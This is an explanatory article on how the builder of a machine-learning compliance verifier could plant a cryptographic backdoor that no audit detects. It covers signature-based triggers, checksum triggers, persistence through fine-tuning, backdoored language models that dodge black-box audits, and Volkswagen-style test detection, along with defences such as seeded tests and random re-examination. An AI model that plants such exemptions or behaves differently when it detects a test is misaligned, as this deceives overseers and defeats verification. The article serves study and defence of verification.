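# Undetectable backdoors and trust in machine-learning verifiers

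## What is a machine-learning verifier, and why does it matter who built it?

A machine-learning verifier is a trained model that examines records of someone's conduct and reports whether they broke an agreed rule. The records might be a data centre's activity logs, a company's source code, or users' conversations with a chatbot. The output is usually "violation" or "no violation". People who study how rival states could police an agreement about artificial intelligence are interested in such models because the records needed to check compliance are too many for human inspectors to read and too sensitive for a rival's inspectors to see.

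Three parties have a stake in a verifier. The *builder* trains or supplies the model. The *inspected party* is the party whose records the model examines. The *relying party* has to trust the verdicts of a model it did not build. If the builder is also the inspected party, the relying party learns about any cheating only through a model that came from the party being inspected.

### Proposals for AI inspectors

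Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a design in which country X trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and country Y has to run it on the inputs and outputs of its AI systems. The classifier sends X only a tiny message, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", and Y can check that nothing larger gets out. Flagged items could go to a multinational committee for review. They would hide the classifier's workings from Y to keep Y from learning how to get around it, and they estimate that development would take one or two years. The country that wants the verdicts builds the model, so Y has more to worry about, because a rival's software is reading its secrets. For other jobs they suggest an "evaluations bot" that two countries would build together and both trust, though they warn that an AI system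 capable enough for some of these jobs may not be trustworthy.

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype in which a language model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The model reads one party's private files and answers another party's questions, but it can only return True, False, Unsure or Error. Rowstron tested it on the published code of 21 computer-science papers, asking for instance whether the code implemented the system that the paper described. Verifying a treaty between states would be very different, because the files' owner would have both the motive and the means to fool the auditor.

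Cankaya wrote *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with a US–China agreement in mind. In the proposed system, devices in the data centre record a hash of the network traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The other side later picks fingerprints at random, and the data centre's owner must load the matching records onto a sealed set of computers on the premises. Software there checks the records against the rules, and Cankaya expects AI "inspector agents" to handle questions of judgement, such as whether a model's output served a banned purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) applies the same idea to laboratories, where an AI would screen code, experiment logs and research documents, and might report only the findings that bear on compliance. One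 difficulty it lists is making sure that the reviewing AIs are not themselves trying to sabotage verification.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

These designs deliberately keep the answer short. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would have compliance tests output as little as a yes or a no, because anything longer could leak sensitive information. Rowstron calculates that an answer with four possible values carries at most two bits, so a session of forty questions leaks at most about eighty bits, too few to copy out a model's weights or a 256-bit key.

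Because of this secrecy, the relying party cannot check the evidence behind a verifier's report of "no violation", since that evidence is the material the inspected party would not show. A human inspector who finds nothing wrong can describe what she looked at, and a colleague can review her account. Rowstron's auditor does write out its reasoning, but it encrypts that record so that only the audited party can open it, and the relying party receives only the answer and a signature.

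A verdict of "violation" starts an inquiry, either by Scher and Thiergart's committee or by whatever procedure the parties have agreed, so the builder will learn of false accusations. A verdict of "no violation" closes the matter, and in Cankaya's system the default disclosure is then as little as the list of fingerprints checked. If the model lets cheating through, the builder and everyone else may therefore never find out, unless the parties arrange a second check on cases that passed.

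Publishing the software gives limited assurance when a language model makes the judgements. Rowstron publishes the auditor's full source code, and the sealed environment proves that this code ran, but the code mostly supports the model. In the prototype, the audited party also chooses which outside model the auditor uses, such as GPT or Gemini, and supplies the access key. This is harmless for checking research papers, but between rivals it would let the inspected party choose the model that judges it.

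### Countries A and B

Suppose two countries, A and B, agree that neither will run a training job above a certain size at any computing facility without declaring it. Each facility keeps a log in a fixed format, with one line per job giving its start time, number of chips, hours of running, average power draw, and the volume of data moved between chips. Meters that both sides trust write the log, so A cannot invent entries, but it can still influence them, for example by choosing the second at which a job starts. Neither country will show its logs to the other, so a verifier reads each line and outputs "violation" or "no violation".

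Country A trains this verifier, and B can examine it before accepting it. Depending on the deal, B may have *black-box access*, where it can only submit log lines and see verdicts, or *white-box access*, where it can see the whole model. A may want its own oversized training jobs to pass.

Cankaya would not agree to this in B's place. His draft counts as "always untrusted" any software that the relying party did not make at home, unless someone can formally verify it, meaning prove mathematically that it does what it should. B could instead train its own verifier, as country X does in Scher and Thiergart's scheme. But B would need the computing power and the engineers, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the lack of these as the reason people outsource model training. A would also have to let B's software read its logs,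 and could refuse on the same grounds on which B distrusts A. If an agreement uses a single shared verifier, someone has to train it, and whoever does has an advantage over the other side.

### How a network stores what it has learned

Most modern verifiers would be neural networks, which compute their output through many steps of simple arithmetic. One unit of such a network might receive three numbers from a log line, scaled to lie between 0 and 1: chips 0.9, hours 0.8 and data traffic 0.7. It multiplies each by a number called a *weight*. With weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, the products are 0.9, 0.4 and 1.4, which add up to 2.7. The unit then subtracts a threshold, say 2.0, and passes the result, 0.7, to the next layer of units. If the result were negative, it would pass on zero. A network consists of many such units arranged in layers, and the last layer gives the verdict.

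The builder sets the weights by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. Training starts from random weights. The training program then repeatedly feeds in log lines for which the right answer is known, compares the network's verdict with that answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The result is a file of numbers in which no single entry stands for a rule. Scher and Thiergart give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta whose 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes. A verifier for log lines could be far smaller, but B can still read every number in the file and not know how the network will treat a line that B has never tried.

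### Three ways to get a wrong "no violation"

**Ordinary error** is the familiar kind of failure. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on readings that graphics chips already report about their own operation. They tested it over five rounds in which they tried to evade it with 20 families of tricks, and it reached 98.2% accuracy. At that rate, a facility with 10,000 jobs a month would get about 180 wrong verdicts a month. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* illustrates where such errors can fall. A verifier trained only on power readings from Llama models in training correctly placed training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, close to its reference. It placed the running of finished models and the training of an image-recognition network further away, but BERT-base, an older language model, came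 out near the boundary. An inspected party can exploit these weak spots, but it has to find them first, and B can look for them too. A and B also share some interest in fixing them, at least where the errors are false alarms against A.

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model give a chosen wrong output on inputs that carry a particular mark, the *trigger*. **An outsider can plant a backdoor** by poisoning the training data. For example, it could add log lines that show forbidden jobs, all with the same odd digits in the power reading, and label them "no violation". The network would then learn to treat those digits as a sign that there is no violation. In this case the builder is also a victim, and it can hand over its data, search the data for the poisoned lines and train again. Goldwasser and colleagues judge, from earlier work on statistical detection, that backdoors planted this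 way are probably not completely undetectable.

**A backdoor planted by the builder** takes away most of this help. Country A chooses the training data, draws the random starting weights, runs the procedure, and can alter the finished file before B sees it. There is no honest copy to compare it with, and any training records come from A, the party under suspicion. In a verifier, such a backdoor acts as an exemption that lets A's marked violations pass as compliant. It is a *keyed exemption* if only the holder of a secret, the *backdoor key*, can make working triggers. B can't use a keyed exemption, even if B suspects that it is there.

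If B catches a violation that the verifier passed, A can plausibly call it a mistake, given an ordinary error rate of one or two per cent. Cankaya raises this problem for verification systems generally. A technical mismatch does not show whether the cause was covert evasion or a malfunction, and a cheat who can count on the benefit of the doubt has less to fear from detection. He lists backdoor detection in inspector agents as an open research question, and asks whether random probing could at least deter builders from trying.

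### Crypto AG

Suppliers have sold governments deliberately weakened security equipment before. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, made cipher machines that governments used to scramble diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 Greg Miller of the Washington Post, working with the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF, reported, drawing on a classified CIA history, that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the machines' algorithms weakened so that they could read the messages. More than 120 countries bought the machines, including Iran, India and Pakistan. The BND left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. In November 2020 the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee reported that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign intelligence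 services were behind the company.

According to Miller's account, the agencies wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that would look like human error if found. Country A would want the same of its verifier. But Crypto AG's machines exposed customers' secrets to the supplier, while A's verifier would hide A's own conduct from its customer. Crypto AG's weaknesses were also discoverable. Engineers at the company who knew nothing of its owners came across some of them, and the scheme lasted partly because most customers lacked people with that skill. Nuclear inspectors, who often have to measure with equipment the host country has handled, have worked on a similar problem for decades. Machine learning adds the possibility of a weakness that even skilled examiners would miss, and the reason lies in cryptography.

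### Locks that anyone can check and only one person can open

Some calculations are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Multiplying the primes 7,907 and 7,919 takes a minute with pencil and paper and gives 62,615,533. Recovering the two primes from that product by hand means trying up to nearly a thousand candidates. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply instantly, but no known method recovers the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary machine. More generally, a *one-way function* is a function f for which anyone can compute f(x) from x quickly, but given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, no feasible computation finds an input that produces the same value, except with a vanishingly small chance of success.

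A *digital signature* builds on such functions. The signer generates two matching keys, a *signing key* that stays secret and a *verification key* that anyone may have. The signer uses the signing key to compute a signature for a message, a string of digits specific to that message. Anyone with the verification key can then test whether the signature fits the message. Nobody without the signing key can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signatures on messages of their own choosing. Software companies sign their updates, as Scher and Thiergart note, so that every customer's machine can check that an update is genuine but no customer can forge one. A program can therefore contain the complete test for a valid signature, and a person who reads the program still cannot produce a signature that passes. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the builder of a classifier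 can use signatures to give it a backdoor that only the builder can trigger.

A longer key is harder to guess. Cryptographers state this length as a *security parameter*, written λ, which is typically 128 bits. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all.

Guessing is the simplest attack, and nobody has proved that a clever shortcut does not exist. Proving that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in mathematics. Cryptographers therefore rely on *hardness assumptions*. They name a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve efficiently, and show that breaking the scheme would mean solving it. A large enough quantum computer would factor big numbers quickly, so cryptographers also work with other problems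 that they believe would resist it. Claims that a backdoor is *computationally undetectable* depend on the same kind of assumption. An auditor with feasible computing power who could tell the backdoored model from an honest one could also solve the problem that cryptographers believe is too hard.

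## How can a verifier carry an exemption that only its builder can use?

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier uses the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on applications it had kept back and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has also given itself a way to get any application approved by changing a few of its least significant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would have turned down. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Yuval Ishai, a cryptographer at the Technion in Haifa, similarly says that a key holder might be tempted to tell friends how to adjust their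 data slightly to get favourable treatment.

When Country A trains the verifier that reads A's logs, it is in Snoogle's position, except that A both provides the cleaning service and uses it.

### Honest training, backdoored training and activation

The 2022 definition uses three procedures. Honest training takes labelled examples and returns a classifier, h. Backdoored training takes the same examples and returns a classifier, g, and a backdoor key. Activation takes any input x and the key, and returns a slightly different input x′ for which g gives the opposite answer. The builder fixes in advance how far x′ may be from x, for instance by setting a maximum number of changed digits. Without such a limit, every classifier would count as backdoored, since anyone can turn a rejected application into an approved one by swapping in a different person's application.

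In the example of the two countries, h is the verifier that A should have trained and g is the one it delivers. The input x is the log line of an oversized training job, which g would flag. The input x′ is the same line with a few low-order digits changed, and g passes it.

Nothing so far keeps the backdoor secret. For that, imagine that B writes a test program, D, which submits as many inputs as it has time for, looks at the verdicts, and finally outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest". The backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if every efficient D satisfies

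|Pr[D outputs 1 when testing h] − Pr[D outputs 1 when testing g]| ≤ ε(λ)

where λ is the security parameter and ε is a negligible function, meaning that as λ grows it eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and every other fraction of that kind. In words, B's best test would cry "backdoored" almost exactly as often at an honest verifier as at a rigged one, so B learns practically nothing from the outcome. The formula describes what happens as keys get longer. It gives no figure for a 128-bit key, and anyone who wants one has to take it from the particular cryptographic scheme that the builder used.

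A stricter version, white-box undetectability, lets D read every weight as well. The constructions that follow reach only the black-box version.

### A checksum beside the classifier

The trigger has to fit inside the input, and the log in the example has only five numbers per line. So suppose the meters also record each job's power draw once a minute. A week-long job then produces 10,080 readings, and the last digit of each has almost no bearing on whether the job was too large.

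Goldwasser and colleagues start with a version that needs no cryptography, adapted here to the log. A sorts the readings into groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" for each. The checksum holds if, in every group, the number of readings that end in an odd digit matches A's choice. For example, suppose there are three groups of four readings and the secret pattern is odd, even, odd. If the last digits are 3, 8, 1, 4 in the first group, 7, 2, 5, 0 in the second, and 6, 2, 9, 4 in the third, the counts of odd digits are two, two and one. Only the first group fails to match, and A can repair it by raising the 4 to a 5.

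Each group matches by accident with probability one half, so with three groups, one line in eight would satisfy the checksum by accident. With 128 groups, the chance is 1 in 2^128. A needs to change at most one digit per group, and on average about 64 of the 10,080 digits, each by a single unit.

The checksum also has to become part of a neural network. A unit that outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise, can act as a logic gate. With two inputs, weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2, it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. Lowering the threshold to 1 makes it compute OR, and a unit with one input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of 0 computes NOT. Combinations of these gates can perform any calculation on bits, so a network can compute the checksum. A builds the checksum this way and runs it in parallel with the ordinary classifier. A final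 gate outputs "no violation" if the checksum holds and the classifier's verdict if it fails.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out two flaws in this version. Someone who reads the network can find the checksum, and whoever finds it can use it, because the weights contain the secret pattern. B might not even need the weights. If B knew how A had grouped the readings, B could work out the whole pattern from a single marked line just by counting the odd digits in each group.

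### The signature version

Replacing the checksum with a digital signature repairs the second flaw. A generates a signing key, which it keeps at home as the backdoor key, and a verification key, which it writes into the model. The model treats part of each input as a message, w, and the rest as a possible signature, s, and computes

g(w, s) = "no violation" if s is a valid signature on w, and h(w, s) otherwise.

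To exempt a line, A signs w and writes the signature where s belongs. The original construction has one more bit that lets the key holder choose the output, but A doesn't need it because A only ever wants one output. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, this method gives every training procedure a backdoor that is black-box undetectable. The builder can add the check to any finished classifier without the training data, and so could anyone else who handled the file before delivery.

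Using a signature requires a longer trigger. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) tried the idea on image classifiers with two signature schemes. A signature takes 64 bytes (512 bits) in Ed25519, a common scheme, and 2,420 bytes in Dilithium2, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. At one bit per power reading, an Ed25519 signature would occupy about eight and a half hours of the log and a Dilithium2 signature nearly two weeks. The five original numbers could not hold either signature, because even at 64 bits each they total only 320 bits.

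The log is also harder to manipulate than the bank's files, because trusted meters write it while the job runs and A cannot edit it. Snoogle sees a complete application and then edits it, and the definition of activation assumes that kind of freedom. A would have to steer the readings by adding or dropping a little work on the chips each minute, and it would have to know the message before it could sign it. A could get around the second problem by signing everything the meters had recorded up to the last nine hours and encoding the signature in the remaining readings. A must then get every bit right or build in some tolerance for errors. The mathematics does not rule any of this out, but it assumes control over the input that A might not have.

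### Why no test finds it

The proof shows that if B had an efficient program D that could tell g from h by submitting lines and reading verdicts, D could be turned into a program that forges signatures.

The two models give the same verdict on every line without a valid signature. If D never submits a validly signed line, it gets the same answers it would have got from h and reaches each conclusion with the same probability. Any difference in D's behaviour therefore comes from runs in which it did submit one. If D tells the models apart 10% of the time, it must produce a valid signature at least 10% of the time.

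Suppose someone who has only the public verification key wants to forge a signature. This person trains an honest classifier, adds a signature check that uses the key, and runs D on the result. Answering D's queries requires only checking signatures, not making them, so the forger can simulate g perfectly. The forger also checks each line that D submits, and the first valid signature found is the forgery. The whole procedure takes little longer than running D. So if D is feasible and works noticeably often, forging signatures is feasible too, which contradicts the assumption that the scheme is secure.

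The argument holds however clever D is, and whether or not its inputs look like real log lines. It also holds if B has the model's full description, because the description contains only the verification key. Goldwasser and colleagues state the stronger result that even with all the weights, nobody without the signing key can feasibly find a single input on which g and h disagree. If B submits a million violations of its own, g will treat each one exactly as h would. Running more tests makes no difference unless they include some of A's marked lines.

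The exemption doesn't reduce accuracy, for the same reason. If ordinary log lines had a noticeable chance of containing valid signatures, anyone could forge signatures by copying log lines. So the two models practically always give the same verdicts on B's labelled test set, including the same mistakes. Ngo and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their classifier scored 80.11% both before they added the signature check and afterwards on images without a valid signature. They ran the check as a separate program next to the network instead of building it into the weights, so the experiment confirms the logic of the override but doesn't show how well the check could be hidden inside a network.

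B therefore cannot infer from a high score whether g has an exemption. Even if B compares g with its own verifier on thousands of jobs, any disagreements it finds will be ordinary errors.

### Seeing triggers does not help to make them

Suppose a defector brings B a hundred of A's marked lines. With the checksum version, B could work out the pattern and exempt its own jobs, assuming both countries submit their logs to the same verifier. With signatures, B can't do this, because old signatures don't help it make a new one. If B copies A's signature onto the log line for one of its own jobs, the check fails and g gives its normal verdict. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*.

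Their formal definition compares two attackers with access to the backdoored model, only the first of which can request marked versions of any inputs it likes. Each tries to produce two inputs that are close together but receive different verdicts, and the first may not hand back a marked input it was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if the first attacker does at most negligibly better than the second could.

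The comparison is necessary because most classifiers have such pairs anyway. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) give the geometric reason in *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes from a course at MIT. If each input is 10,000 random bits and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, the inequality in the notes implies that about 99% of all inputs lie within 300 flipped bits of one it gets wrong. Anyone who searches well enough may find some of these weak spots, so an outright ban on new triggers would fail even without a backdoor. With the key, A can exempt any line it chooses without a search, and nobody can learn the trick by watching.

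To prove the property, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the second attacker can imitate the first. It generates its own keys, puts the verification key into the model, and can then make all the marked inputs the first attacker would have asked for. Since the first attacker cannot forge a signature, any new pair of inputs it finds must exploit an ordinary weak spot that the original model also has.

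In the version that Vaikuntanathan and colleagues sketch for their students, the last part of the input holds a short message and its signature, and the model checks only whether those two match. Someone who saw one marked input could therefore copy its ending onto any other. In the 2022 construction, the signature covers the rest of the input, which prevents the copying but requires A to settle that part before signing.

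Non-replicability keeps A's exemption private, but it doesn't hide the exemption's existence once a marked line leaks. B could submit the leaked line and get "no violation", then change one digit of the signature and get "violation". B would then have good evidence of cheating, though it still couldn't exempt its own lines.

### Fine-tuning leaves the exemption in place

B might try to remove the exemption by *fine-tuning* the delivered verifier, which means training it further on B's own examples. To decide which way to shift each weight, the training program calculates how the error would change if that weight alone moved slightly. Together, these rates of change are called the *gradient*, and training this way is called *gradient descent*.

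Goldwasser and colleagues proved a persistence theorem, which states that for every network N and every loss function (the formula that scores a network's errors), a builder can construct a network N′ that gradient descent does not change. N′ gives the same output as N on every input, has one extra layer, and is only a constant factor larger.

The proof puts three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that outputs their majority vote. The unit gives each copy's output, 0 or 1, a weight of 1 and compares the sum with a threshold of 1.5. Changing a single weight inside one copy can alter at most that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Changing a single weight or the threshold of the final unit also makes no difference, within wide limits, because the three copies always agree and their votes add up to 0 or 3. Since moving any one weight slightly has no effect on the output,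 every entry of the gradient is zero, and a training program that follows the gradient leaves the network unchanged.

This trick would not fool a careful relying party. Training changes an honest verifier's weights, so B would notice if hours of fine-tuning changed none of them. Three identical copies of a network in one file are also easy to spot. The proof covers losses that depend on the network's outputs, which excludes weight decay, the common practice of shrinking every weight a little at each step.

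The signature check survives fine-tuning less conspicuously. Suppose its last unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, and on a line without a valid signature the sum is −3. If the training program nudges one of the check's weights, the sum might become −2.99, and the unit still outputs zero. Since the nudge doesn't affect the error, the program does not change the check's weights while it adjusts the ordinary classifier. B would see its verifier improve on the examples it cares about, but the exemption would remain. Only validly signed lines could disturb the check, and B cannot make them. Goldwasser and colleagues offer this as an intuition about most natural versions of the construction, but their formal theorem is the one about three copies.

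They left open whether their white-box constructions, which hide the secret in a network's random starting weights, could also survive further training. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of one of them, but its evaluation did not cover further training.

### The check is there in the weights

The builder has to write the signature check into the model, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce one. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied what an attacker can install by labelling training examples according to a secret rule. If such examples were enough to teach a model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and obtain the rule too. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples,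 and the defender can reconstruct any rule it does install.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion weights, using rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the secret was which one of the 16 positions mattered, the backdoored models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy after training on 10,000 triggers, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the secret was a set of 16 multipliers in a sum with wrap-around, attacker and defender both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The models had memorised most of their training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new ones. A signature check is a far more intricate calculation than that sum, so it is hard to see how anyone could plant one by slipping bad examples into A's data. Kaneko classes the 2022 signature construction as direct modification of the model. These results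 do not show that B is safe from poisoning in general, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which B would not normally have.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that someone who has the model may be able to detect the backdoor in the signature construction, and that they made no effort to hide the signature check. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues state that the construction is not white-box undetectable, since an auditor could look at the verification circuit directly. In its plainest form, that circuit would be a block of units with weights like 1 and −1, running alongside a classifier whose weights are irregular decimals.

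The 2022 paper also describes a four-layer check, based on a different signature scheme, that would look more like a naturally trained network, but its authors could not prove that the check is hidden. An auditor with white-box access might therefore find A's signature check. The auditor still could not trigger it, but B could reject the verifier without triggering it.

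## Can planted test violations or spot checks expose the exemption?

If A keeps the weights to itself, B can still study how the verifier behaves, most obviously by writing log lines that describe forbidden jobs, submitting them, and counting how many the verifier reports. These planted lines are called *seeded test violations*.

### What 3,000 correct verdicts prove

Suppose B submits 3,000 seeded violations and the verifier flags every one. If it missed a fraction p of violations like these, it would catch all 3,000 with probability (1 − p)^3000. For p = 0.1%, this is about 5%, so B can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate on such violations is below about 0.1%. A verifier that missed 1% of them would have one chance in 12 trillion of catching all 3,000, so B can rule out a builder who did the job badly.

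A real verifier would probably do worse. With the 98.2% accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, it would get about 54 of the 3,000 wrong, and B would estimate the true miss rate at roughly 1.3% to 2.3%.

Either estimate holds only for lines like those B planted. If B divided its 3,000 tests evenly among 30 kinds of training job, each kind would get 100 tests, and a perfect score would only put the miss rate for any one kind below about 3%. The tests would give no guarantee for a kind of job that B left out.

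B cannot include lines that carry A's trigger in the test. A line written without the secret pattern satisfies the 128-group checksum with probability 1 in 2^128, so the chance that any of a billion such lines does is about 3 in 10^30. A valid signature is no easier to produce by luck. An honest verifier and a rigged one are therefore practically equally likely to get a perfect score. If B thought before the test that there was a one in five chance that A had planted an exemption, B should still think so afterward. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about the bank, whose random spot checks will miss wrong decisions on inputs that are rare in ordinary data.

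### Why more tests or cleverer tests do not help

Testing adaptively, by choosing each line based on earlier verdicts, would barely help B. Against the checksum, a verdict of "violation" rules out only one of the 2^128 possible patterns, the one that this line would have matched. Until B hits the right pattern, every verdict is the one an honest verifier would have given, so B learns nothing else that could guide the next guess. More realistic lines do not improve the odds either.

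A larger test set improves the first estimate. With three million perfect verdicts instead of 3,000, B could estimate that the miss rate is below 0.0001%. But B would need about 1.7 × 10^38 tests for an even chance of finding the pattern.

The problem also affects audits of a training service. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that a service which promises this protection can secretly withdraw it. The service trains without the protection whenever a customer's dataset contains a message with a valid signature. An auditor will practically never see this happen, no matter how many datasets it submits. The proof covers every differentially private training method, as long as secure signatures exist.

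### Triggers that B can guess

A could also cheat without cryptography, by training the verifier to pass any job that starts on a certain date or, if the verifier reads source code, any file that contains a certain word. B can find such triggers by trying dates or words from a list. If the trigger has k unpredictable bits, B has an N/2^k chance of finding it by trying N of the 2^k possibilities.

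| Trigger | Possibilities | Unpredictable bits | Chance with 3,000 tests | Chance with a billion tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date within one century | 36,525 | about 15 | 8% | certain |
| Two words from a list of 20,000 | 400 million | about 29 | 1 in 130,000 | certain |
| Three words from the same list | 8 trillion | about 43 | 1 in 2.7 billion | 1 in 8,000 |
| A 64-bit key | 1.8 × 10^19 | 64 | 1 in 6 × 10^15 | 1 in 18 billion |
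| A 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 | 1 in 10^35 | 3 in 10^30 |

The table overstates B's chances because it assumes that B knows which list to search. A trigger such as "the number of chips is a multiple of seven and the job starts on a Tuesday" has very few unpredictable bits, but B might never think of it. But simple triggers also turn up by accident. If one violation in 1,000 contains the trigger, 3,000 seeded violations will include about three that do, and the verifier will pass all three. So B should look at what the missed lines have in common as well as count them.

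In experiments with language models, detection also depends heavily on what the tester knows. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), audits that looked only at a backdoored model's outputs failed when the auditor did not know the trigger, but simple queries found the backdoor directly when the auditor did. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions. Their fixed black-box tests exposed this at most 17% of the time when the auditor knew which politician, and never otherwise. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with backdoors and secret loyalties, judges purely black-box evaluation insufficient for national security.

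### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could detect emissions tests. In an American test, the car runs on rollers and must follow a published speed profile, such as FTP-75, which lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out from the engine software and its documentation how the cars detected emissions tests. If temperatures and air pressure were within a wide normal range when the engine started, the software assumed that a test was under way. It then compared the distance the car had covered with the time since it had started moving. For each known test, the software stored two curves giving the shortest and longest distance that a car following the test's driving profile could have covered at each moment. Later versions stored up to seven such pairs. Once the car's distance fell outside all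 of them, the software switched to its normal driving mode, in which the car could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software could tolerate mistaking a real trip for a test, because the car would only run clean for a while.

Cruder methods of evading emissions tests have also worked. Contag and colleagues report that General Motors fitted Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 with software that used the air conditioning to tell whether the car was being tested, because testers at the time left it off. They also found that the Fiat 500X cut back part of its emission control 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started.

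In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the nitrogen oxides that Volkswagen diesels emitted on the road. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators uncovered the test-detecting software after these results raised questions. Contag and colleagues found that the software was still improving in December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating. Versions from that month also checked the angle of the steering wheel, presumably because a car on rollers does not need steering. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company in September 2015, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000. That month the regulators also announced that they would start screening cars for such software.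 By 2 November, California's regulator was writing to Volkswagen about evidence of it in larger, 3.0-litre diesels as well (CARB, 2015).

Volkswagen's software looked for signs of a test, so regulators could catch it with any test that it did not recognise. A could similarly build a verifier that is strict with lines that look like B's tests and lenient with the rest. B could counter this by making its seeded violations look like real jobs and mixing them into the normal stream of logs. This would not expose a keyed exemption, because the exemption responds only to the mark.

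The road measurements are the more useful precedent for B because the researchers measured the pollution with their own instruments and did not need to know how the software cheated. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method that also relies on testing vehicles, since outsiders can't easily spot cheating in complex code.

### Re-examining cases that passed

B's equivalent of a road measurement is *re-examination*, in which B takes some of the real lines that the verifier has passed and checks by a separate method whether the jobs broke the rule. The trigger changes only a few last digits, so an oversized job still used too many chips for too long. Someone who checks the job itself will see this without knowing that a trigger exists. If B re-examines one passed line in twenty, each marked violation has a one-in-twenty chance of being selected, whether the backdoor key has 10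 bits or 10,000. The share B should re-examine depends on what it takes to deter A. The method works under three conditions.

The second check has to be independent of A. If B runs the line through the same verifier again, or through another one that A supplied, a marked violation may pass again. B could use its own software, or human inspectors who compare the power records with the chips on site. Even if the check recognises only 80% of violations and covers one line in twenty, each marked violation would still have a 4% chance of being caught. A could look for ordinary weak spots in the second method, but its key would not help it find them.

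The selection must be random and unpredictable to A. If A knew in advance which lines B would pick, it would mark only the others, much as Volkswagen could prepare for a public speed profile. The selection should therefore happen after A can no longer change the log. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a *coin-flipping protocol* to produce trustworthy random numbers for training, which would also work here. Each country picks a long random number and sends the other its hash. Then both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the lines. Neither country can steer the sum, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's.

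B should also not use the verifier's confidence to choose which cases to re-examine. Focusing on the least confident cases would steer B away from the marked lines. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version of their construction for models that output a score between −1 and 1, in which a valid signature produces exactly −1 or 1, the most confident scores possible.

Finally, B needs access to the original evidence, because a checker that sees only the verdict or A's summary has nothing to re-examine. The meter records have to survive until cases are selected, and the checker has to be able to trace each line to a real job. This access brings back the secrecy problem that led the parties to use a verifier. But re-examination exposes only the selected cases, and A might accept that if a small committee or a sealed computer on A's premises did the checking.

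When re-examination finds a violation, A can still call it an ordinary error, but B can use the seeded tests to check that claim. Suppose B re-examines 1,000 passed lines and finds five violations, after seeded tests have put the miss rate at no more than 0.1%. Ordinary error would explain five misses only if there had been about 5,000 violations, nearly all of which the verifier had flagged. If it flagged only ten that year, error is a poor explanation. If A objects that its real jobs were unlike B's tests, B could submit copies of the five lines with a few last digits changed. If the verifier flags the copies after passing the originals, A has to explain why such a small change affected the result.

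### What stored inputs can prove later

Secrets sometimes leak years later, as Crypto AG's did. After such a leak, B may be able to find out which lines A marked, if the parties have stored every line the verifier read. The lines could stay on A's premises while B holds a hash of each, so A could not change one unnoticed. How much B can prove from the archive depends on the type of backdoor.

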